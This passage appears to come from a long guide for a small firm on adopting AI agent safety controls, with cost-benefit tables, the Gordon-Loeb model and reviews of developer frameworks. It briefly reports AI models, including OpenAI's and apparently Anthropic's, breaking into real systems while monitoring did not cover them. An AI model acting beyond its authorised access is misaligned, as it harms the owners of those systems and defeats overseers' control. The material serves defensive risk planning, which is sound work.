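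Observers disagreed about the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were negative at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, that the old policy already contained an escape clause, and that admitting a constraint is better than maintaining a promise one will not honour. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

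In August 2026, OpenAI moved towards stricter rules by announcing that it would rework its Preparedness Framework, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI wants the new version to combine its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards, and to reflect future models and the environments in which they run. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

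One outdated part of the April 2025 version was its guidance for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had not defined safeguards for that level, and its instruction was to halt further development until it had specified suitable ones. The framework therefore offered the least detail at the level Astra was approaching.

A shop that had tied itself to Anthropic's current policy would have lost its pause rule in February because of a competitive argument that did not apply to it. If the shop switches off its agent for a night, customers wait until morning, but no reckless rival gains control of a dangerous technology, so the shop has no competitive reason of that kind to remove its off switch. A shop tied to OpenAI's practices would have had the opposite problem in August, taking on more monitoring when OpenAI extended its own, which uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity it covers.

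Drift becomes apparent when an employee cites a rule that no longer exists, or when a link on the firm's website leads to a different text from the one the firm adopted. It can happen quickly. Anthropic issued version 3.0 on 24 February and version 3.4 on 8 July, so a firm that checked in early January and again in mid-July would have found five new versions.

The firm should save a dated copy of every document it borrows from and name that version in its baseline and in any public claim. One named person should check for revisions each month and decide whether any affects the product. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of the recent versions. Where a developer does not publish comparisons, an engineer can compare two saved copies. Most revisions will take little time to review. Version 3.3, for example, mainly changed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons and the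 timing of some risk updates. At 20 minutes a month, the monthly check takes four hours a year and costs the example firm $400.

Automatic adoption keeps a firm's guidelines from going out of date, which is useful because the developer learns about new attacks before a small firm does. The person assigned to read updates can get most of that benefit by acting on security fixes at once and leaving policy changes for the next regular review. If nobody will read the updates, following the current version may be less risky than relying on a saved copy for technical advice, but the firm should not publicly promise to follow it.

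### Controls without a track record

A leading developer's published guidelines may describe controls that it has only planned or has applied to only some of its systems, though readers tend to assume it has proved them at scale. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that companies often commit to developing a safeguard without specifying it.

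In August 2026, OpenAI explained that its monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered all runs in which models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring was not running on the model behind the break-in. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

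This is evidence of poor coverage, but it does not show whether the monitor would have caught the attack if OpenAI had switched it on. A borrower who copied the monitoring method exactly could still have repeated OpenAI's mistake of leaving out the system that caused the harm.

At the example firm, the same mistake might begin when support staff start handling refund requests by email with the agent's help. The refund classifier still checks only the chat window, so its reports look fine even though the emailed requests go unchecked. The firm can detect this by comparing the number of refunds it paid through the agent each month with the number of requests the classifier checked. If it paid 3,000 refunds and the classifier checked only 2,800 requests, at least 200 refunds were paid without a check.

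Before borrowing a control, the firm should find out how much evidence supports it. The weakest evidence is an announcement that a developer intends to build the control. The evidence is stronger if the developer runs the control and has tested it, and stronger still if outsiders have tested it. A few controls also have a record of incidents they stopped or missed. The firm should still test the control in its own system, because a control that works on research agents may do badly on questions about parcels.

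Supporters can reply that OpenAI found the gap, published it and corrected it, which a small firm with an untested home-made monitor might never do. That is a good reason to prefer the revised control to the original, but also a reason to wait some time before depending on new controls, unless the danger they address is already present. Meanwhile, the firm can rely on simpler measures, such as the daily cap.

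### Shared weaknesses and a seller's interests

If many firms adopt the same rules, they share any weaknesses in those rules, which makes an attack more profitable. Suppose a criminal has to spend $20,000 worth of effort to find wording that defeats a set of refund checks. The example firm's daily cap would limit the first day's takings to $6,000, and the firm would probably notice that it had reached the cap. If 100 shops had the same checks and the same cap, the criminal could take $600,000 on the first day.

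Frontier developers may already have copied gaps from one another's safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, 11 other companies followed, and many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks, most scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Copying may explain part of these shared gaps, although companies in a young field could have left the same gaps independently.

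Password rules are an older example. NIST's 2003 guidance encouraged organisations to require complicated passwords and regular changes, and offices around the world adopted such rules. Users responded by making small, predictable edits to their old passwords. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 accounts at a university that required regular changes. Given an old password, their software could find the next one within three seconds for 41% of the passwords it tried. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017.

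Common practice is also a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A seller's guidelines may also shift duties to customers, some of which can be unrealistic. Providers commonly advise customers to have a person review the model's output where appropriate. If the 40-person example firm made this a rule for every conversation, at two minutes each, it would need about 6,700 hours of review a month, equivalent to 38 full-time jobs.

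Both problems are hard to see from inside one firm. A sign of the first is that the firm's incidents closely resemble those at other firms with the same controls. A sign of the second is a list that assigns many tasks to the customer and few to the provider. Besides comparing the list with NCSC-NZ's guidance, the firm should consider whether the provider could carry out each duty better, and ask the provider about this before accepting the work.

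The firm can reduce shared weaknesses by adding a few checks based on facts only it has. It might compare the claimed damage with the product's usual faults, or flag customers whose refund rate is far above the shop's average. An attacker who has studied the published rules won't know about these checks, and wording that works at another shop may fail at this one. The firm should disclose that it checks refunds but keep the exact thresholds private.

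The strongest argument for common rules is that they also spread fixes faster. When a shared guideline changes, every firm that follows it can learn of the flaw on the same day, while a firm that writes all its own rules has to find it alone. Disclosure by one company can help others in the same way. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

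The advantage depends on how quickly somebody finds the flaw and how many firms then act. It should be greatest for ordinary software security, where thousands of organisations face the same attacks and researchers constantly look for weaknesses. The example firm therefore has good reason to use common rules for its passwords, servers and access keys. They help it less in deciding which refunds are suspicious, because its products, prices and returns policy differ from other shops'.

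## Comparing the options in one calculation

To compare its options, the example firm can subtract what each set of controls costs in a year from what it gains:

net gain = reduction in expected loss + other gains − building costs − running costs − added liability

Other gains include extra sales and lower insurance premiums. Added liability is the expected cost of claims that adoption creates, such as a lawsuit over a public promise the firm did not keep. The example firm sets both at zero, which favours wholesale adoption because that option is the most likely to end in a broken promise. The calculation also leaves out the drafting time that a borrowed list saves, because a firm that relies on its provider's defaults drafts nothing.

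### The totals for the example firm

| | Provider's defaults | Tailored set | Wholesale set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in expected loss, each year | $0 | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost in the first year | $0 | $45,000 | $250,000 |
| **Net gain in the first year** | **$0** | **$30,000** | **−$160,000** |
| Cost in the second year | $0 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| **Net gain in the second year** | **$0** | **$55,000** | **−$80,000** |

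Over two years, the tailored set gains $85,000 and the wholesale set loses $240,000. At these prices, the wholesale set would lose money even if it prevented every incident, because it would save only $150,000 a year, less than it costs in either year.

In the first year, the wholesale set costs $205,000 more than the tailored set and saves another $15,000, or 10% of the expected loss. The extra controls would therefore pay for themselves only if the expected annual loss exceeded $2.05 million ($205,000 ÷ 0.10). In the second year, the extra cost falls to $150,000 and the threshold to $1.5 million.

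If the firm wrote its own rules and ended up with the same controls as the tailored set, it would spend about $6,000 more on drafting and gain about $24,000 in the first year. Each percentage point of loss reduction that its engineers missed would cost it another $1,500 a year.

### Testing each control separately

A set of controls can save more than it costs overall and still include some that cost more than they save, so the firm should apply the rule to each control. But controls overlap: a daily cap and employee approval can both stop a runaway refund fault, so crediting each with the full saving would count the same money twice.

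The firm can avoid this by adding controls one at a time, starting with the one that saves the most per dollar, and counting only what each saves beyond the controls already in place. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives a similar example, in which an imaginary manufacturer checks whether each additional $1 million of security spending would cut its expected loss by more than $1 million.

The next table divides the tailored set's $75,000 saving and $45,000 cost in this way. The split of the savings is another assumption.

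| Control, in order of saving per dollar | First-year saving | First-year cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, separate account, isolated server | $34,000 | $3,000 | $31,000 |
| Spending caps and off switches | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Consultant's two-day attack | $6,000 | $2,400 | $3,600 |
| Test conversations | $6,000 | $4,400 | $1,600 |
| Action log | $6,000 | $4,700 | $1,300 |
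| Employee approval above $100, with training | $10,000 | $9,800 | $200 |
| Classifier for refund conversations | $3,000 | $13,700 | −$10,700 |
| Choosing the controls and keeping records | None | $4,000 | −$4,000 |
| **Total** | **$75,000** | **$45,000** | **$30,000** |

On these figures, leaving out the classifier would raise the firm's first-year gain to $40,700. But the expected loss covers only two kinds of large incident, and a classifier might also stop everyday refund fraud. At an average refund of $30, the classifier would break even if it stopped about 30 more wrongful refunds a month, or 1% of all refunds. The firm can run the classifier over past refund conversations to see whether it would have caught that many.

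Employee approval barely pays in the first year, so the $100 threshold matters. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of where to put human review. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of one review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* the extent to which errors spread. The average cost per action is

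*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

If errors don't spread, *β* is zero, and the firm should review every action when *h* exceeds *c* and none otherwise. A two-minute approval costs the example firm $3.33. If employees catch every mistake, requiring approval for $150 refunds saves money once more than about 2.2% of them are wrong. For $30 refunds the threshold is 11%, so the firm should require approval only for the larger ones.

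Errors might spread if a customer who succeeds with a false claim tells others. Some review can then be worthwhile even when *h* is below *c*. With *β* at 1.5 and *h* at 80% of *c*, the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of actions. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities, so the model is better for deciding what to measure than for setting a precise threshold.

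### How much the assumptions matter

Little evidence supports the assumed 50% cut in losses, so the firm should work out how small the cut could be before the tailored set cost more than it saved. UK government guidance calls this break-even point a switching value, as Designing Buildings' *Switching value* explains. Here it is $45,000 ÷ $150,000, or 30%. In the second year, when the firm pays only running costs, a cut of about 13% would be enough to break even.

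The chance of the $1 million incident matters too. This table varies it and keeps the chance of the $100,000 incident at 50%.

| Chance of a $1 million incident | Expected annual loss | Tailored set, first-year net gain | Wholesale set, first-year net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $70,000 | −$10,000 | −$208,000 |
| 4% | $90,000 | $0 | −$196,000 |
| 10% | $150,000 | $30,000 | −$160,000 |
| 20% | $250,000 | $80,000 | −$100,000 |
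| 40% | $450,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 |

At 40%, the wholesale set is better than the provider's defaults, so a firm comparing only those two would adopt it. But the tailored set would gain $160,000 more. Even if the $1 million incident were certain every year, the expected loss would be $1.05 million, still too little to justify the extra controls.

A lower false alarm rate would not change the ranking either. At 0.05%, the wholesale set would cost $160,000 in the first year and save only $90,000.

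The tailored set's advantage is less secure. If the firm had to pay $225 an hour for all the work, the set would cost about $101,000 in the first year and $45,000 in the second, and would barely break even over the two years. If insurance reduced the firm's own saving to $15,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the set would cost more than it saved in each year, though some of the cheaper controls might still save more than they cost.

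Tests can replace some of the guesswork. Srivastava (2026) proposes in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* that a control be assumed to work only as well as tests can support. If the firm plants 29 false refund claims and its employees catch them all, it can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of similar claims. To raise that catch rate to 95% at the same confidence, they would have to catch all of 59 planted claims. This test doesn't measure how often customers make false claims, so the firm still has to estimate that from its own records.

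### A firm for which the answer reverses

The extra controls can be worth their cost when an incident costs much more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments.

Suppose a telehealth company's agent reads patient records and answers questions about medicines. The company faces a 10% chance of a $20 million incident and a 50% chance of a $1 million one, so its expected annual loss is $2.5 million. If the controls cost as much and work as well as they do at the example firm, the company gains $1,205,000 in the first year from the tailored set and $1,250,000 from the wholesale set. A bank whose agent can move customers' money might be in a similar position.

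The wholesale set comes out only $45,000 ahead of the tailored set, and would fall behind if the extra controls cut losses by eight percentage points instead of ten. The company could probably do better by adopting only some of the extra controls. The monitoring model and alert review cost $126,000 a year, excluding setup. If they provided nine of the ten extra points, adding just those two to the tailored set would beat the wholesale set by $99,000.

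The telehealth company could also give the agent less access. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models firms that give more capable AI systems wider access to data and more power to act before their controls can contain the damage. Where a breach is very costly, as Choi says it is in healthcare and financial services, a better model can lead a firm to use AI less, because the expected damage grows faster than the productivity gain. This effect disappears if the firm can adopt the better model without giving it wider access, so the telehealth company might let the agent see a patient's current prescriptions but not the full medical history.

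### The Gordon-Loeb model

A well-known model from information security gives a rough ceiling on spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer database. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and *v* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the firm spends *z* on security, the chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is

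[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar makes the information safer, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount makes it perfectly safe. In their model, the firm can't change how often attackers try, and it cares only about its average result, however widely the possible losses vary. The firm already has some security in place, so it pays no fixed cost before new spending starts to work.

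For two broad families of the function *S*, they prove that the best level of spending is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. It is often much lower. The simplest case is

*S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)

where *α* measures how productive the spending is. If $37,500 would halve the example firm's expected loss of $150,000, then *α* is 1/37,500. At that point the next dollar saves exactly one dollar, so the firm should stop there, having spent 25% of the expected loss. For this version of *S*, 25% is the highest share that can ever be worthwhile.

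Darapaneni and colleagues apply the 37% ceiling to controls on AI agents. For the example firm, the ceiling is about $55,000. The tailored set costs less than that in both years, while the wholesale set costs more than four times as much in the first. Fixed costs raise the ceiling, so if $25,000 of the building work had to be finished before any control helped, it would be about $80,000.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit held for every function that met their assumptions. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to many more functions, but it is not universal. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart considerably from the original assumptions. Willemson then found a counterexample that meets all the assumptions, in which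 the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, that level can approach 100%.

These counterexamples assume that a firm can remove a threat completely by spending enough. Suppose spending $140,000 would eliminate the $150,000 expected loss, and each dollar removed about the same amount of risk. Spending half as much would bring only about half of the $10,000 net gain, so the firm should spend the full $140,000, or 93% of the expected loss.

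The ceiling can also be too low when attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models both sides and finds that the original model often recommends too little spending, and that a rational defender may spend as much as the full potential loss.

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) objects that the 37% rule assumes the firm finds the best set of measures for any given budget. A firm that adopts a list wholesale does not try to do this, so it could stay under the 37% ceiling and still buy the wrong controls. The ceiling is a useful warning against overspending, but it does not replace testing each control.

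### Harm to others, ruinous losses and legal duties

The expected loss includes only what the firm would pay. If its customer records leak, customers may lose time and money that the firm never repays. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms whose clients cannot observe their security spending, and finds that these firms spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses.

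A firm can make the same correction by adding other people's losses to its own. If the $1 million leak also cost customers $1 million, the total expected loss would be $250,000 a year. The tailored set would prevent $125,000 of that, which makes it look much better. The extra wholesale controls would prevent another $25,000, which is still far below their cost.

Ruinous losses need separate treatment, because a firm that closes has no later years in which to offset the loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason. If a $1 million incident would bankrupt the example firm, its chance of bankruptcy within ten years is about 65% with the provider's defaults, 40% with the tailored set and 34% with the wholesale set. All three chances are alarming, and the owners would do better to look for insurance or delete customer records they no longer need than to spend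 $150,000 or more a year to cut the chance from 40% to 34%.

Srivastava handles this with a limit on expected loss that no amount of profit can override. In an invented case, a company plans to have an agent handle 1,644 refunds a day and accepts an expected loss of up to $300,000 a year. Automated checks have the highest net value of the designs compared, about $2.01 million, but leave an expected loss of $333,033, so the company has to reject that design. If it cuts volume to 1,400 refunds a day, the same checks meet the limit and still have a net value of $1.71 million.

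The example firm must also meet its legal duties, whatever the calculation shows. It has to tell EU customers that they are talking to software, even if the notice costs more than it saves. Because this duty applies under every option, its cost does not affect the comparison. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of human review, which EU data protection law requires for some decisions with legal effects on a person, whatever the review costs. The firm should mark such controls as fixed and apply the net-gain rule only to the rest.

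### When to repeat the calculation

**New powers for the agent** can change the result most. If the firm raised the refund limit to $1,000, a refund fault might cost $500,000 instead of $100,000, and the expected loss without a baseline would rise from $150,000 to $350,000. Srivastava requires new evidence whenever an agent gains authority or people review its work less closely, and restricts how far old evidence can support higher limits or volumes. In the invented refund case, a pilot with 300 refunds a day meets the loss limit without any controls. To meet that limit at 1,644 refunds a day, the company would have to stop 75% of unsafe refunds, but its reviewers could stop only about 31%.

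When the example firm changes models, it needs to run another 300 test conversations, which cost $1,000 to read. If the new model is more capable, the firm should avoid widening the agent's access at the same time, because it would then have trouble telling which change caused a problem.

When the developer publishes revised guidelines, the firm can evaluate each new or changed control as a separate purchase. It has already paid to build its existing controls, so for those it should compare only future running costs with future savings.

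After an incident, the firm can replace the assumed cost in its calculation with the real one, and may learn which control failed. One incident, like a year without any, is little evidence of how often incidents happen. The firm should still check quickly for a second incident, because attackers may come back. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original Gordon-Loeb model to attacks that arrive in groups.

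A new law can make an optional control mandatory or increase the cost of an incident. A product change, such as a move into credit decisions, can also bring the firm under an existing law.
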